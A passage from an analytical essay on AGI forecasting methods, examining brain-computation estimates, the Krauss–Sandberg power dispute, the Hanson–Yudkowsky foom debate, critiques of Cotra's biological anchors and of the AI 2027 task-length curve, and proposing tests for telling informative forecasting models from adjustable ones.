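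Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Two critics, Rodgers and Rowe, offered six examples, including the work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler found flaws in the three examples from psychology and accepted the other three as good practice, because it was clear what those theories ruled out. Kepler's theory that planets move in ellipses could easily have failed, because an ellipse can't pass through just any set of planetary positions.

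Estimates of the brain's computation can't even be shown to fit the data, because nobody has measured how much computation the brain does. Researchers often defend them instead by pointing to a result that seems reasonable. In his chess comparison, for example, Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used a thirtieth of his brainpower on the game. But few readers would have called a third or a three-hundredth absurd either, so this check could hardly have failed.

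### A ten-terawatt brain

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap, made a version of this criticism in reply to the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss argued in 2015 that a computer with the capability of the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of all the power humanity used. He put the brain's consumption at 10 watts and assumed that the energy efficiency of computers doubles every three years. Closing the gap would then take 40 doublings, or 120 years.

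Sandberg objected that assuming a number of operations per second for the brain and then calculating the energy required "will give you any answer you want". The calculation just multiplies operations per second by energy per operation. He put the average for computers then in use at 25 nanojoules per operation, and a good graphics processor at 0.04 nanojoules. The table applies both energy values to figures he mentions for the brain.

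| Assumed operations per second | Power at 25 nanojoules each | Power at 0.04 nanojoules each |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 250 kilowatts | 400 watts |
| 10^16 | 250 megawatts | 400 kilowatts |
| 10^18 | 25 gigawatts | 40 megawatts |
| 10^22 | 250 terawatts | 400 gigawatts |
| 10^25 | 250,000 terawatts | 400 terawatts |

The first two rows are the ends of a range he attributes to Merkle, and the third is the median of the estimates AI Impacts had collected. Sandberg had used the last two in an earlier post, to be cautious. Krauss's 10 terawatts corresponds to 4 × 10^20 operations a second at the average efficiency. Krauss's date also depends on the doubling time. Using the 1.57 years Sandberg cites instead of three cuts the wait from 120 years to 63.

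Sandberg also compared Krauss's figure with what machines could do. Graphics processors could already transcribe speech fairly well, but if Krauss was right, the hardware doing this had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity. Sandberg thought speech recognition was a small part of what a brain does, but a larger part than that. His argument, like Drexler's comparisons, depends on a guess about how much of the brain the task uses, but it gives a reason to doubt the high figure that doesn't come from multiplying assumptions together.

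### Trying an idea on nearby cases

The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader complaint about arguments of this kind in *Vet Abstractions*. His main criticism of AI risk discussions comes from his wariness of abstractions that nobody has checked. He grants that people who learn to write coherently with a difficult concept are right to be proud, but he thinks this is no reason to trust the concept so much. He suggests finding examples and testing which abstract claims hold for them, or starting from patterns in the examples and asking which abstractions fit.

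His 2008 post "Test Near, Apply Far" gave similar advice. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far* summarises it as avoiding the invention of abstractions that deal only with distant things, and making sure that the abstractions one uses are also useful for nearby cases. Tests need data, which can come from distant things if they are easy to observe. Astronomers could test Newton's laws on the planets, but there is no human-level machine to observe yet.

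The post was part of Hanson's debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, about whether an AI could quickly improve itself far beyond its rivals. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. The debate begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. As a real case, Hanson then chose Douglas Engelbart, who planned in 1962 to use computers in this way. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. But it never came close to dominating anything, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

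Yudkowsky instead thought that human brains had taken over, and Engelbart had not, largely because brains were faster at turning their output into the means of further improvement. Engelbart's failure is a problem for a theory in which any set of mutually improving tools takes off, but we would need more cases to choose between two explanations of why he failed.

Concepts such as effective horizon length and the brain's FLOP/s also need to be tested on similar cases, such as chips and small animals. Counting transistor switches as operations overstates a V100 chip's capacity 200,000-fold. If a machine with a brain's computing power could be expected to match that brain, today's supercomputers should match a spider's agility and vision.

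### Yudkowsky's case against biological estimates

The spider example comes from Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. Yudkowsky thinks supercomputers do a poor job of matching spiders, and that this counts against using the brain to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level general ability, will arrive.

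Yudkowsky mainly argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth of computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and almost no idea how much the computing power needed falls as knowledge grows. He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date without knowing today's minimum.

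A brain shows how much computation one product of evolution uses, and Yudkowsky sees no reason for an AI to use the same amount. He compares computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that such a forecast is absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He expects that a forecast based on computation would look just as absurd if we knew as much about how each uses computation.

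Yudkowsky also distrusts the history of such forecasts. Moravec used the computation of one brain, someone around 2006 used the computation of all evolution, and Open Philanthropy used the training of a brain-sized network. Each later forecaster could say that the previous one had picked the wrong biological quantity. Yudkowsky cites a rule, which he credits to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule, with a median of 2050. In an imagined dialogue with Open Philanthropy, he suggests that the thirty-year figure came from "tunable underdetermined parameters", such as the assumption that better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years.

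Yudkowsky describes Moravec as predicting strong AI for about 2010, but several commenters on his essay thought he had misread Moravec. Paul Christiano pointed to a passage in Moravec's 1988 book predicting that $10 million supercomputers would have enough computing power by 2010, but $1,000 personal computers only by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo cited a passage that put human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. That forecast would break Platt's rule, and it could not yet have failed in 2021.

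Platt's rule also has a free parameter, the choice of which forecasts to count, and anyone who wants to confirm or reject the rule can do so by adjusting it. One reader fitted a line to a collection of past forecasts and found that a forecast made in 2020 should have looked more than thirty years ahead. When he dropped all predictions for dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the median was 25 years.

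Yudkowsky makes a better argument when he tests the model on the past. If algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should have been able to match anything achieved in 2021 with about fifty times as much computation. He found this unbelievable, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to make networks of more than a few layers work. The winner of a 2007 prize for predicting film ratings averaged 107 small models, because there was not yet a standard way to get better results from one much larger model. Gundlach's experiments later supported part of his objection by showing that the advantage of transformers over older networks grew with scale, so no single compute multiplier captures it.

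### Karnofsky's reply, and the case for counting computation

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, replied that most of this criticised an assumption Cotra had not made, that developers would build AGI by training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020. She argued that once developers could afford to build it that way, somebody would probably have done so, either by that method or more cheaply. On this reading her estimate is a rough upper bound on the compute required, and better methods not yet invented would only bring the date forward.

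A method gives an upper bound only if it works, and Yudkowsky had already suspected that a network of GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Developers have since gone well beyond that level, but they changed the training as well as the size, so this doesn't settle whether he was right. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the scaling trends have mostly held since 2020, and that the largest change was the arrival in 2024 of models that compute for longer before answering. He did not think this was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

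Yudkowsky was right that engineers would find designs that need less computation, but wrong about which ones. He gave mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of their parameters at a time, as an example of what might come next, but said he didn't expect them to succeed. Mistral's recent large models use this design.

In the essay, an imaginary Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't call the estimate predictably too high and also deny that it is an upper bound. He partly accepts this and separates two claims. He says that the biological calculation shows very little about dates, and that his own view of AI suggests Cotra's dates are too late. He refuses to give a median year for that view because he thinks naming years harms thinking, so his view is harder to test than Cotra's model.

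Karnofsky replied to the comparison with 20 watts that computation is not an arbitrary choice of measure. He would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and if no better measure existed. His reply implies that computation roughly meets these conditions. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether machines with an insect's or spider's computing power can do what the animal does. There is no agreed standard for deciding this.

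Carl Shulman, commenting on the essay, gave another reason to start from computation. The computing power used in AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour has grown by only a few, so computing power is the largest source of change to model. Vanessa Kosoy objected that a constant number of researchers can keep finding better algorithms. She doubted that the old search methods used in chess could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computation.

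Christiano asked whether hardware or software contributed more to progress in computer chess, and the same data gave him opposite answers depending on the task he held fixed. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have won that tournament with about 50 times less spending on computation, and modern hardware with far more than 1,000 times less, so by that standard hardware mattered more. But if the target is the playing strength of 2015, software looks much more important, because nobody could scale the old program up that far.

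Karnofsky also denied that the model leads everyone to 30 years. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report to get 15 years or less. This is a fair answer to Platt's rule, but it doesn't rebut the charge that the model is adjustable. If careful readers can get dates 25 years apart from one model, much of the result comes from the readers.

### One or two inputs

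The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model depended on fewer inputs than it seemed to. According to Astral Codex Ten, he called it a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-run growth of computing power, would continue indefinitely. If it does, people will eventually be able to afford even a simulation of evolution, whatever the other inputs are. He added, almost in passing, that the result also depended on her forecast for algorithms, which rested mainly on one paper about image classifiers.

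Alexander was unconvinced by the point about Moore's Law. He wrote that the model also assumes no meteor hits the Earth, and that it still does a useful calculation given its assumptions. But he agreed with nostalgebraist that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers.

Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the published rates, and expected many readers to want a different value. Besides the 16-month halving time for image recognition, her sources gave 13 months for a kind of optimisation problem and 13 to 36 months across six older fields. She chose two to three years. The choice affects when the gap of twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and her medium-horizon anchor closes. With her long-run rates for prices and spending, it closes around 2042 if the halving time is 13 months and around 2052 if it is 36 months.

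One can also choose a date and calculate how fast effective compute must grow to cover twelve orders of magnitude between 2020 and that date.

| Date the author wants | Growth in effective compute needed per year |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 16 times |
| 2035 | 6.3 times |
| 2040 | 4 times |
| 2050 | 2.5 times |
| 2060 | 2 times |

An author who doesn't know the growth rate can defend any of these dates, but measuring part of it narrows the range. With physical compute growing 3.6 times a year, the slowest published rate of algorithmic progress (1.1 times a year) gives 2040, and the fastest (300 times a year) gives 2024. No transformative AI arrived in 2024, so the fastest rate and a requirement of twelve orders of magnitude can't both be right.

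Corrected growth rates also helped move the later version's forecast to 2030, close to many current forecasts, though Crox's lower compute requirement contributed at least as much. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, because fixing one or two inputs would have produced a valuable prediction six years early. The new rates came from measurements of what companies had bought and built, so they were not chosen to produce the 2030 date. Cotra's estimates of spending growth and the price of computation had also been close.

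However, the 2030 date matches other forecasts but has not yet been tested against an event. Forecasters read each other's work and use the same data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The correction also came after people's expectations had changed. A model with this many inputs can be corrected in many ways, and the corrections that lead to an expected date will attract the most attention. Alexander considers whether the anchors averaged out well by luck, and finds it hard to tell.

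He also reports that keeping only the middle anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result, so the forecast is less sensitive to the weights Cotra gave her hypotheses. It also mainly takes one number from biology, the twelve orders of magnitude, and correcting the growth rates doesn't test that number. The charge that the model can be made to give any answer is therefore fair to the original median of 2050, which depended on a rate she had chosen with little evidence, but less fair to her framework, because other people could use it to find the weak input, measure it and see what changed.

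### A curve that hardly needs its data

Forecasts that don't estimate the brain's computation can have the same problem. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with a model of when AI systems would be able to replace programmers. The pseudonymous critic titotal argued that one of the model's curves made it predict an early date almost regardless of the starting data.

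The curve describes the length of task an AI can complete. In ordinary exponential growth, this length doubles at regular intervals. On an accelerating curve, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes five months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time:

- 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ... = 50 months.

The sum never exceeds 50 months, no matter how many doublings are added. An AI on this curve could therefore do tasks of unlimited length within about four years, whatever task length it started from. The table shows how long it would take to reach tasks of 1,000 hours.

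| Length of task at the start | Doubling every 5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 60 months | 36 months |
| 1 second | 109 months | 45 months |
| 1 millisecond | 159 months | 48 months |

With regular doublings, starting from a millisecond instead of 15 minutes delays the result by more than eight years. On the accelerating curve the delay is one year, even though an AI that could manage only a millisecond of work would be useless. The answer depends instead on how much less time each doubling takes than the last. Starting from 15 minutes, the wait is 46 months if the reduction is 5 per cent and 23 months if it is 20 per cent.

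The forecasters defended the accelerating curve by arguing that going from one-year to two-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also argued that an AI that could do everything people do would have no obvious limit on task length. These are reasons to expect acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it has started or how strong it is. The forecasters also revised the model in response to criticism, and their later work relates task length to effective compute, another quantity outsiders can measure.

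The forecast date barely moved when the starting length varied, because the curve made that length almost irrelevant. An ordinary sensitivity test could therefore have made the forecast look more robust than it was. A useful test has to vary the shape of the curve as well as the numbers in it.

### Telling an informative model from an adjustable one

These disputes suggest five tests for a model: whether its author fixed the inputs before seeing the answer, which outcomes it rules out, how well it predicts new data, whether readers can see how sensitive its answer is to the inputs, and whether independent methods agree with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that outsiders attack the main assumptions of influential forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes.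 Language models drafted this report for the research organisation RAND under the direction of human researchers.

Inputs are least likely to be chosen to fit a wanted answer when someone measured them for another purpose. Lennie was studying how much energy the cortex uses on signalling and had no predicted date for AI to defend. Moravec had a physical reason for switching from neuron counts to volume, a change that raised his total for the brain tenfold, but an author who can choose a new ratio for each book has a free parameter that can be used to adjust the total.

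It is harder to say which outcomes a forecast rules out when it is a probability distribution. Cotra's original distribution put 10 per cent of its probability before 2031 and about 22 per cent after 2100, so no single date would refute it. Such forecasts can still be compared by how much probability they gave to what happened. If transformative AI arrives by 2031, a forecaster who gave that a 50 per cent chance will have assigned it five times as much probability as Cotra did. If it has not arrived by 2052, Cotra, who gave that about a 50 per cent chance, will have assigned it ten times as much probability as someone who was 95 per cent sure it would arrive by then.

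Yudkowsky argued that anyone whose model is good enough to date AGI should also be able to make bold predictions about the years before it, which could be checked sooner. Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending partly meet this demand, but they concern what developers buy rather than what a given amount of computation can do. The lifetime anchor does concern what computation can do, and training runs have already used more computation than it specifies. Few other parts of these models have been tested in this way, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved forecasts by which to judge its accuracy.

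For each main estimate, the table lists the largest choice still open, a finding that would count against it, and the evidence so far.

| Estimate | Largest remaining choice | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina | Ratio of brain to retina | A complete artificial retina that needs far more than 10^9 instructions a second | Networks that predict retinal cells need more, but nobody has built a complete retina |
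| Trained networks | Share of the brain that does the same job | An everyday human task that takes more computation than the estimate allows for the whole brain | Classifiers keep getting cheaper, but still do only part of what people do |
| Synapse count | FLOP per synaptic event | A fully mapped animal that simple models can't reproduce | Simple neurons reproduce some of a fly's reflexes, but no model does everything a worm does |
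| Energy ceiling | Erased bits per useful operation | A brain process that computes while erasing almost nothing | Some cell machinery comes close to the limit, but nobody has shown that the brain computes with it |
| Cotra's anchors | Training compute required | Transformative AI with far less compute, or none long after the highest anchor is affordable | Compute has passed the raw lifetime anchor without transformative AI |

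Carlsmith and Cotra show clearly how their estimates depend on their inputs, because both published ranges and explained which inputs mattered most. Readers can replace Carlsmith's 100 FLOP per event with 1,000 and see the effect. Moravec gave a single figure for each step, though his arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to redo. Cotra also let readers change her inputs, but a published range can still be too narrow, as Marius Hobbhahn's complaint about her fixed halving times shows.

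Agreement between methods is the hardest test to apply. Sarma and colleagues consider the recent shift towards earlier dates more credible because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. But experts and traders can read the models, so the three are not independent. Survey answers also depend on the question. In the survey they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

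Among the brain estimates, those based on synapse counts and those based on trained networks share the fewest assumptions, since one starts from cells and the other from working software. Carlsmith's synapse count gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The visual cortex comparison gives 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^15, depending mostly on how much of the visual cortex's work one assumes the network does. The overlap between these ranges is only weak support for the estimates, because ranges that each span a factor of 10,000 can overlap even if their middle values differ by a factor of several thousand.
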